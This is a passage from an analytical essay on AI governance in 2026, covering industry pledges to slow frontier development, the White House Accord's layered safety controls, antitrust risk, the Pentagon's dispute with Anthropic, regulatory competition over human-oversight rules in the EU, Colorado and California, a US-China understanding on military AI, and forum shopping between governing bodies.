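Embedded evaluators would address the detection problem. METR needed about eleven weeks inside Anthropic to assess how much progress there had sped up. If a period in the game is three months, that is quick enough for restraint to hold at δ = 0.5. But an evaluator at one company can reassure only that company's rivals. Anthropic would need comparable evidence about OpenAI, Google and the rest before it could make its own restraint depend on theirs. The evaluators would also have to be free to report a breach to rivals. They could do so without revealing trade secrets if the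 agreed limit were simple enough that they could just report whether the company had kept to it.

The pledges also left out China. Berkowitz quotes Amodei acknowledging that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states. If they slowed down more than that, Chinese developers would overtake them. Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. By his own reasoning, if the lead is shorter than a year, an agreement among American companies cannot safely provide that much time. The plan then depends on the agreement with authoritarian states, which is probably the hardest step.

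In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives create a race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. An agreement to slow down equally would tend to preserve the existing order, which suits the leader. Amodei's essay presents pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes restraint easier for a leading company to accept, but gives companies further back a reason to refuse or cheat. Musk's and Altman's endorsements suggest that they either saw enough danger to accept those terms or did not expect the agreement to bind them.

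### The White House Accord

On September 29, the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and of the chip company Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces much of the text, whose title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It sets out four layers of control:

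- Each company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

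The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the text leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law but creates no new legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

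The signatories did not agree on what the accord was for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility for safety.

A company could satisfy all four layers of the accord while developing AI as fast as before, provided that its controls kept up. The accord is therefore not the agreement to slow down that Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier. It could help detect breaches of such an agreement, but it doesn't define what a breach would be.

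The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies accepted some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

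Deadlines make some failures easy to see. If one of the six companies has no auditor on January 1, the others and the public will know. They will find it much harder to judge an auditor's quality, and each company picks its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Even so, an audit would make a company easier to check than before if it had never let an outsider examine its controls.

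Companies in a hurry can bypass their internal controls. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball's summary of that report, executives called for faster testing in company emails, and the testing then took place without appropriate security checks. An internal team like the one the accord requires might have raised the same concerns, but it would have needed the power to delay the tests.

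### The legal risk of agreeing

Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to turn their endorsements into a firm agreement. In the United States, competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Six days after that essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI). They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed. In 2007 the US Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors cannot support such a claim without facts that suggest an agreement. If the companies did agree, their concern for safety might not excuse it. In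 1978 a professional society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures, and the Court rejected that argument.

Companies that limit themselves through separate public statements are relatively safe in court, but such statements do little to restrain anyone. A written limit with monitoring and penalties could restrain them, but it would also give a plaintiff the clearest evidence of an agreement. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it may therefore discourage the written terms, monitoring and penalties that a conditional commitment needs.

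Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable because companies could use the same talks to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. A law that set the limit would avoid much of this problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

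### When a customer objects to the limits

Customers can also pressure AI companies to weaken oversight. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense was using Anthropic's models on its classified networks, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its officials said they did not intend either excluded use, but that a private supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.

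Amodei refused to drop the two limits. On autonomous weapons, he argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to operate them without people, and he offered to work with the department on making it more reliable. On February 27, three days after version 3.0 of the scaling policy took effect, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law.

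Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But the agreement allowed all lawful purposes, and US law does not ban autonomous weapons. The department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each attack. After public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit limits on surveillance.

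Anthropic kept its limits, but the department could turn to another supplier. A refusal by one company protects human oversight only if its rivals also refuse or the buyer cannot find a good enough substitute. In the game, Anthropic would have earned 0 for holding back alone, but its actual loss was smaller than that implies. The contract was worth up to $200 million, which is small relative to the company's revenue, and within days its consumer app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. The new customers and OpenAI's decision to strengthen its terms are some evidence for the race to the top.

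A smaller company that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. The department also had powers that ordinary customers lack. A bank that dislikes its supplier's terms can switch suppliers, but it can't order every federal agency to switch too.

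## Competition between jurisdictions over AI rules

The Department of Defense could pressure Anthropic because another company was willing to supply it. Companies can put similar pressure on governments by moving, or threatening to move, to places with weaker rules. A government that wants their jobs, taxes and technology may weaken its rules to attract or keep those companies. Scholars call this regulatory competition and have disagreed for half a century about whether it lowers or raises standards.

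### Why standards might fall or rise

In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made the best-known argument that competition between jurisdictions leads to a race to the bottom. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Managers largely choose the state, and Delaware earned much of its revenue from incorporation fees. Cary argued that Delaware therefore wrote rules that favored managers over shareholders, and that other states followed. Three years later Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied that investors pay less for shares in companies with bad rules, so managers who need capital have a reason to choose a state with good ones.

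Whether a race starts depends partly on how much business would move. Suppose two similar states both require human review of AI decisions, and the rule is worth $6 million a year to the residents of each. If one state drops the rule, companies that pay $8 million a year in taxes move there. That state gains a net $2 million and the other loses $8 million. The other state then drops its rule to win the companies back, and both end up with the same companies as before but $6 million worse off. If only $3 million in taxes would move, neither state gains by dropping the rule, so no race begins.

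Large markets can raise standards elsewhere. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust, which federal law allowed to be stricter than the national ones. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling in California. Other states adopted the same limits, and Congress later raised the national standard towards them. A manufacturer that has already paid to meet a strict standard also has a reason to want its rivals to meet it.

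The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the Brussels effect, in which companies around the world follow European Union rules without any treaty. Bradford gives five conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to local consumers. Companies must also find it easier or cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to keep separate versions for different markets.

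### Whether human oversight travels with the product

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who studied the European single market, explained why some standards survive competition better than others. A product standard applies to what a company sells, such as a car's brakes. A country can enforce it on all domestic and foreign sellers in its market, so it gives foreign sellers no advantage there. A process standard applies to how the company makes the product, such as working hours in the car factory. It raises local producers' costs, while imports from places with weaker rules may look identical and sell for less. Scharpf expected competition to weaken process standards unless they also improved the product in ways buyers notice.

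Human oversight involves both product and process standards. A rule that an AI system must have a working stop control is a product standard, and the control stays in the system wherever the developer sells it. A duty to have a trained person watch the system and use the control is a process standard. A bank that uses the same software in two countries can meet that duty in one and drop it in the other.

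Suppose a developer sells a million licences a year, a fifth of them in a country that requires a stop control costing $2 per licence. Leaving the control out elsewhere would save $1.6 million a year, but maintaining a second version would cost $5 million, so the developer includes it everywhere. Now suppose a lender makes a million decisions a year, a fifth of them in a country that requires human review, which costs $4 per decision. Dropping review elsewhere saves $3.2 million a year, and the lender needs only an applicant's address to tell which files require it. The lender therefore reviews only those files, and the rule protects no one outside the country that made it.

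A jurisdiction can still maintain a process standard if the standard applies based on where the affected person lives. A lender that wants customers in Colorado has to follow Colorado's rules for them, wherever it has its headquarters. In the example of the two states, companies would have no reason to move under such a rule, because they would have to provide the same review wherever they were based. The state would risk losing only companies willing to give up its customers.

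Governments have less leverage over AI work that doesn't involve decisions about their residents, such as automated research inside a developer or the coding behind an exported product. A foreign buyer usually cannot tell whether a person reviewed the code. Even where a rule clearly applies, an inspector can check whether a stop control works much more easily than whether an operator is paying attention.

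### Evidence from earlier races

Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. They argue that a regulatory race requires companies to move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. They find that both happen only in rare circumstances. More often, political pressures within each jurisdiction produce a variety of rules. When rules converge, governments have usually harmonised them deliberately or copied one another.

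Even in corporate law, Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that hardly any state besides Delaware was seriously trying to attract incorporations, since most would earn little from them. Delaware has much more to lose. After Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024 and other companies considered leaving, Delaware changed its law in March 2025 to keep them. The change made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit a controlling owner. Supporters thought courts had become too hostile to such deals, so the episode does not settle the dispute between Cary and Winter.

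Evidence on whether US states race to the bottom in environmental enforcement is mixed. In such a race, states would relax enforcement when competing states are more lenient but not tighten it when competitors are stricter. In 2006, Neal Woods found this pattern in the enforcement of surface mining rules. David Konisky looked for it in 2007, using data on how states enforced three federal pollution laws between 1985 and 2000. He found that states did respond to their competitors, but not in that one-sided way.

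These studies cannot show how far standards would fall without a federal minimum, because one was already in place. Some legal scholars, notably Richard Revesz, have argued that states competing for industry would choose sensible environmental standards on their own. Swire disagrees and argues that significant failures would be likely if the federal government repealed its minimum standards.

A study of labour standards is more worrying for human oversight. In 2013 Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati used data on 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that a country's standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The link was stronger for labour practices than for labour laws, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. If human oversight behaves similarly, researchers who compare only statutes could miss most of the decline.

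Competition can also produce moderate rules. *The Race to the Middle*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, argues that US states often converge on mainstream regulation. Companies want rules they already know, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and a state with mainstream rules is less likely to provoke federal intervention. New York modeled its AI law on California's, which fits this account better than a race toward stricter or looser rules.

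### The European Union's postponed oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act classifies uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement as high-risk. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. Article 14 is mostly a product standard. Article 26 adds a process standard by requiring organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

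A company cannot escape the Act by moving abroad, because the Act covers foreign developers that sell in the EU and foreign companies whose AI output people use there. On Scharpf's account, Article 14 should therefore withstand competition fairly well. But an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin, and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and credit assessment, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the duties now begin on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

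One practical reason for the delay, according to the law firm Cobalt, was that technical standards, systems for assessing compliance and the Commission's guidelines were still unfinished. Without them, a developer would know that its system must allow effective human oversight, but not how to prove that it does. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), lists simplification and a lighter regulatory burden among the amendment's aims.

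Competition probably also contributed. Chatham House, a research institute in London, describes a wider European shift from safety towards "competitiveness", which it attributes to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and concern about stifling growth. It adds that France and Germany had already lobbied successfully to weaken the Act's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many other systems depend.

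The unfinished standards are a good explanation for some delay, and concern about competitiveness helps explain why governments accepted such a long one. The Commission's original proposal, published in November 2025, tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final amendment fixed those dates, so the duties will not begin sooner even if the standards are ready early. Fixed dates also help companies plan, which is a legitimate reason to prefer them.

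The same amendment also made parts of the law stricter. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026. Authorities can enforce them against anyone who offers such an app in Europe, and few governments would defend the businesses they hurt. Article 14 imposes costs on developers and, together with Article 26, on many ordinary employers, banks and hospitals. Both measures control access to the market, so Scharpf's distinction does not explain why the bans went ahead while Article 14 was delayed. The difference in who bears the costs explains it better.

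During the delay, people can still generally ask for human intervention when a fully automated decision has serious effects on them, under EU data protection law that has applied since 2018. But the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If that cut-off moved with the start date, as the Commission proposed, developers have 16 more months to sell systems that may never have to meet Article 14.

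Chatham House finds that the Brussels effect has yet to appear in AI, because many governments that might have copied the EU have looked elsewhere for a model. One exception is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires human supervision of high-impact AI, although the government put off fines for at least a year.

A rule can lose its requirement for human review as it spreads between jurisdictions, as happened in Brazil. The country's 2018 data protection law, which drew heavily on the EU's, originally let people ask for a human to review automated decisions about them. The government soon removed the requirement that the reviewer be human. Congress voted to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change, arguing that it would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable. Brazilians still have a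 right to a review, but the review may be automated.

### How Colorado replaced its AI law

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI helped decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It would also have given people a right to appeal against unfavourable decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. In a letter quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), he worried about its effect on an important industry and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. Almost immediately, Polis, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise the law, citing the technology industry's concerns, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

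The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 30 after negotiations over a revision collapsed in August 2025, according to the law firm Clark Hill. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026. According to LexBlog, xAI argued that the law unconstitutionally forced developers to build the state's preferred viewpoints into their products. The federal Justice Department joined the case, alleging that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

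On April 27 a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's original AI law with the attorney general's agreement, and legislators introduced a replacement four days later. One senator voted against the final version, and six House members voted against the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Polis signed the replacement on May 14, so the original law never took effect.

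Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes that the earlier law required, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. From January 1, 2027, companies must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, and explain its role within 30 days if the outcome is unfavourable. People can then ask for meaningful human review. Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to correct it before taking action.

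Human review therefore remained, but only for people who request it after a decision has gone against them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that companies must provide it only where it is commercially reasonable. Under this test, competition could weaken the duty without any further change to the law. If most lenders dismissed their reviewers and answered applicants in minutes, a lender could argue that keeping its own reviewers was no longer commercially reasonable.

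Competition with other states is one possible cause of Colorado's retreat. In February 2026 the software company Palantir, then Colorado's largest public company, announced that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. The Gazette's *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026) notes that Palantir's annual reports had warned that complying with the AI law might be "difficult, onerous, and costly". Denver7 reports that the Common Sense Institute, a think tank that favours free enterprise, estimated that the state would lose 724 jobs if Palantir's Colorado staff left, and could lose 30,000 technology jobs because of the AI rules.

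But the move is weak evidence of a race. Palantir had given no official reason for it when The Gazette covered it that month, and The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the company had also faced local protests over its work for immigration authorities. Its new address was initially a co-working space, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026). Moving to Florida would not exempt Palantir from Colorado's rules on decisions about people in Colorado. The move also cannot explain why state leaders promised in 2024 to rewrite the law.

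Fear that companies would leave may still have influenced legislators. The law firm Taft recalls that many in the industry warned that technology companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. Such a warning can affect legislation even if no company leaves, because legislators may give way before they learn whether it is true. In Carruthers and Lamoreaux's terms, Colorado's government cared about where companies would go, but there is little evidence that the law made them move.

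Lobbying inside the state was a more direct cause. Rodriguez blamed "massive amounts of money" for the end of the 2024 law, according to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). A company that sells to Coloradans has reason to lobby against a costly rule even if it would never leave the state. Critics also had reasonable objections to the original text. The Colorado Technology Association complained that the law's definition of AI could cover all software, and that people who could not tell whether an algorithm had discriminated against them might appeal any decision they disliked.

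LexBlog notes that the effort to amend the law began before President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, so the order cannot have started it. The lawsuit and the June deadline probably hastened the final agreement. Competition between countries also entered the dispute through the federal government. The law firm Proskauer quotes the Justice Department's statement that "America's success in the AI race" depends on removing barriers to innovation. The federal government's concern about competition with China gave it a reason to attack Colorado's rule on decisions about loans and jobs, even though Colorado itself was not competing with China.

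The remaining dispute is over what counts as human review. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect. An October draft presumed that an AI output had materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the presumption would cover a trained reviewer who reached the same answer independently, which would discourage companies from having such reviewers. But agreement with the AI is not enough for an outsider to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. The draft lets a company rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which seems a fair way to distinguish them.

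Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date companies must comply, and for a less prescriptive definition of meaningful review. Crenshaw reads the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. Under that standard, a company could employ a qualified reviewer but allow only ten seconds per file.

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027, and they reward human involvement more directly. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A company can avoid the rules by keeping a reviewer who meets these conditions, which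 gives it a reason to retain reviewers but also a reason to exaggerate what they do.

Each state's rules protect people who deal with companies operating in that state, so each can enforce its own rules without the other's agreement. Colorado may still have to defend its law in court. The law firm Snell & Wilmer warns that xAI could ask for another order against enforcement once the attorney general finishes the rules.

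### The American and Chinese understanding on military AI

States have no comparable leverage over each other's armies. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: that people would take part in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

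The agreement between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI would have very different effects depending on which decisions it covers. If it covers every military decision, a person has to take part whenever a drone selects a target. If it covers only the launch of major operations, a general could approve an attack at dawn and let AI select targets for the rest of the day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account mentioned only the more general aim of keeping AI "always under human control".

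Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. This is plausible for the decision to start a major operation, since leaders generally want to keep that power whatever their rivals do. But for the same reason, the agreement may have changed little. The pressure to delegate to AI is greater once fighting has begun. A crew defending a ship against a swarm of drones might lose the ship if a person had to approve each shot, and an army that expects its enemy not to wait for approval has a strong reason to remove that step.

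A rule requiring human involvement in combat is a process standard that no buyer or border official can enforce. Satellite images can be used to count missile launchers, but they cannot show whether an officer approved a strike, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update. In the repeated game between AI companies, restraint lasted only if the other companies could detect a breach soon enough. A breach by an army might go unnoticed until a war, when the threat to abandon the agreement would no longer deter anyone.

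Informal promises between rivals have sometimes worked. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced parallel withdrawals of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections. Both countries carried out much of what they had promised, although the United States later complained that Russia had not finished. But the two presidents had named the types of weapon and where they would go, so each government at least knew what it had promised.

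In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a closer precedent when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covered a much narrower set of decisions, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so an American or Chinese official who objects to automating a nuclear decision can quote it to colleagues. Officials who object to automating the choice of targets have only Bessent's description of the 2026 understanding, and one of its two versions doesn't cover that choice.

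## Forum shopping and conflicting rules

Forum shopping means choosing, leaving or creating a decision-making body to get a better result. For example, an official who wants a firmer limit on AI in combat than Bessent described could try another body. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and any that dislike the progress there can take the subject elsewhere.

Forum shopping is possible because many bodies deal with the same issue. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* by Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) defines a regime complex as a network of three or more international regimes that deal with one issue, have overlapping members and may interact in troublesome ways. A regime is a set of principles, rules and procedures that shapes what its members expect of one another. AI has a regime complex. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization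 (WAICO)* by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) cites an inventory of more than a hundred institutions, concentrated in Europe, with no clear hierarchy and little division of labour.

### When overlap gives a choice of judge

Overlapping bodies can protect people better than a single body if a company must satisfy all of them, but worse if it needs to satisfy only one. Suppose again that three inspectors each miss 20 per cent of serious problems, independently. If a company needs approval from all three, 0.8 per cent of problems get through. If it needs only one approval and can apply to each inspector in turn, a problem is stopped only when all three notice it, so 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 per cent, get through. A single inspector would let through 20 per cent.

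Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, an American lender could choose its federal supervisor by choosing its type of charter, and the supervisors got most of their funding from fees on the firms they supervised. In March 2007 Countrywide, a giant mortgage lender, moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide was close to failure within a year, and Congress abolished the office in 2010.

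### Four ways to change the forum

Cihon and colleagues list four forms of forum shopping: moving an issue to another body, abandoning a body, creating a new one, and working across several bodies to make them compete.

Intellectual property is an example of states moving an issue between forums. Developing countries wanted the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) to deal with patents and other such rights in trade. Richer countries tried to move the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), and later to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over developing countries' protests. The last step mattered most because the WTO can authorise trade sanctions against a member that breaks its rules. In a smaller case, France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States blocked it in the G7, and negotiations moved to the OECD.

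The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but the stated reasons for leaving have little to do with AI. Companies can also be selective about which bodies they engage with. Cihon and colleagues note that leading AI firms sat on the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give the UN's Internet Governance Forum the same priority. They do not allege that the firms were playing one body against the other.

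Governments may move an issue to a forum with no enforcement power to satisfy voters who demand action while avoiding any duty to act.

Overlapping bodies can also work against each other when nobody is forum shopping. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). But HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 listed them among the gases that rich countries were to cut. Both treaties had sensible aims, but no body had the authority to reconcile them. Countries did not agree to phase down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol until the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

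### Who gains from shopping

Cihon and colleagues report that the United States led most of the successful shifts from one forum to another. A country with a large market can make a new forum worth joining and can make an old one pointless by withdrawing. They expect a similar advantage in AI, where computing power and expertise are highly concentrated.

Weaker parties sometimes succeed at forum shopping too. After the WTO's patent rules took effect, developing countries and health campaigners pressed their case in the World Health Organization and other bodies. In 2001 WTO members declared that the rules should not prevent countries from protecting public health.

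The ban on anti-personnel landmines is the best-known case of useful forum shopping. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which proceed by consensus, produced only restrictions in 1996. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 of them signed a complete ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but most countries gave up the weapon.

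That success has since weakened under competitive pressure. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty in late 2025 and early 2026, citing the military threat from Russia, which borders all five and had never accepted the ban. The treaty was possible because it was negotiated in a new forum without the countries that would have blocked it, but their absence later gave others a reason to leave.

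### The American contest over who regulates AI

Opponents of state AI laws in the United States have tried one federal forum after another. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so he created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from the states concerned. The dispute over Colorado's first AI law later gave the Justice Department an opportunity to use the courts.

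Congress became the main forum again in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. It would override California's rule that developers must publish summaries of their training data. It would also require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

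Two days earlier, OpenAI had published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules first and Congress then adopts the common ones nationally and displaces state laws on the same risks. The plan would require more than California or New York does, including a yearly independent audit and, eventually, an evaluation of the most capable models by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release.

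Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their proposal in July, when they introduced it as the FRONTIER Act. The bill now displaces state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, supported the new version. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, still objected to the pre-emption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

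A Senate draft in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In November, supporters of state laws proposed federal legislation that would leave stronger state laws in place. One such plan appears in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

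### One national rule or many

The best case for a single rule starts with the risks that states share. A model that helps someone attack a power grid endangers every state, whichever one regulates its developer. OpenAI points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and weapons experts that no state can match. A single rule also spares companies from preparing similar documents for many authorities. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, another sponsor, Scott Peters, says he prefers clear, uniform standards to a fifty-state patchwork.

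However, the saving would go mostly to the companies that need it least, because the frontier safety laws cover a handful of very large developers. Small companies are more likely to struggle with differing rules on the use of AI in hiring or lending, and the June draft would not have changed those rules. It would have helped smaller developers mainly by displacing narrower duties, such as California's requirement for training-data summaries.

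Different rules are also less of a problem than conflicting ones. A company can meet California's and New York's different deadlines for incident reports by keeping to the shorter one. Rules conflict only when obeying one means breaking another. In 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case, while privacy laws elsewhere give people a right to deletion. OpenAI's general duty to preserve these conversations lasted about four months. State frontier laws have not yet produced a comparable conflict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and international rules for frontier developers are converging on the same four measures, including a published safety framework.

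The best argument against a single rule is that no other regulator can make up for its weaknesses. Roll Call quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the June draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". A developer that sells in California, New York and Illinois currently has to satisfy all three states. This kind of overlap is protective, and pre-emption would replace it with a single authority.

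Much then depends on that judge. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it, and if it ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that the requirement would therefore bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. Congress could weaken oversight without repealing anything by giving CAISI too few staff.

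The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) answered part of this objection. Under the June draft, state attorneys general could enforce the federal standard alongside the US attorney general, so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". Having several enforcers helps if one of them is idle or under political pressure, but not if the standard itself is too low. The office compared its approach to the Clean Air Act, but that law generally lets states set stricter limits for factories than the federal ones.

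Mortgage lending offers some evidence of how pre-emption can affect competition. In January 2004 the federal supervisor of national banks exempted them from state laws against predatory lending. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar (2019), in *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, found that national banks in states with such laws then made a greater number of complex mortgages, such as loans whose balance could grow over time. Lenders outside the exemption also made more complex mortgages in counties where national banks had a large share of the market, so the exemption set off a local race among lenders. The banking rule removed protections without replacing them with equally strong ones, so a federal AI law with serious duties of its own might not have this effect.

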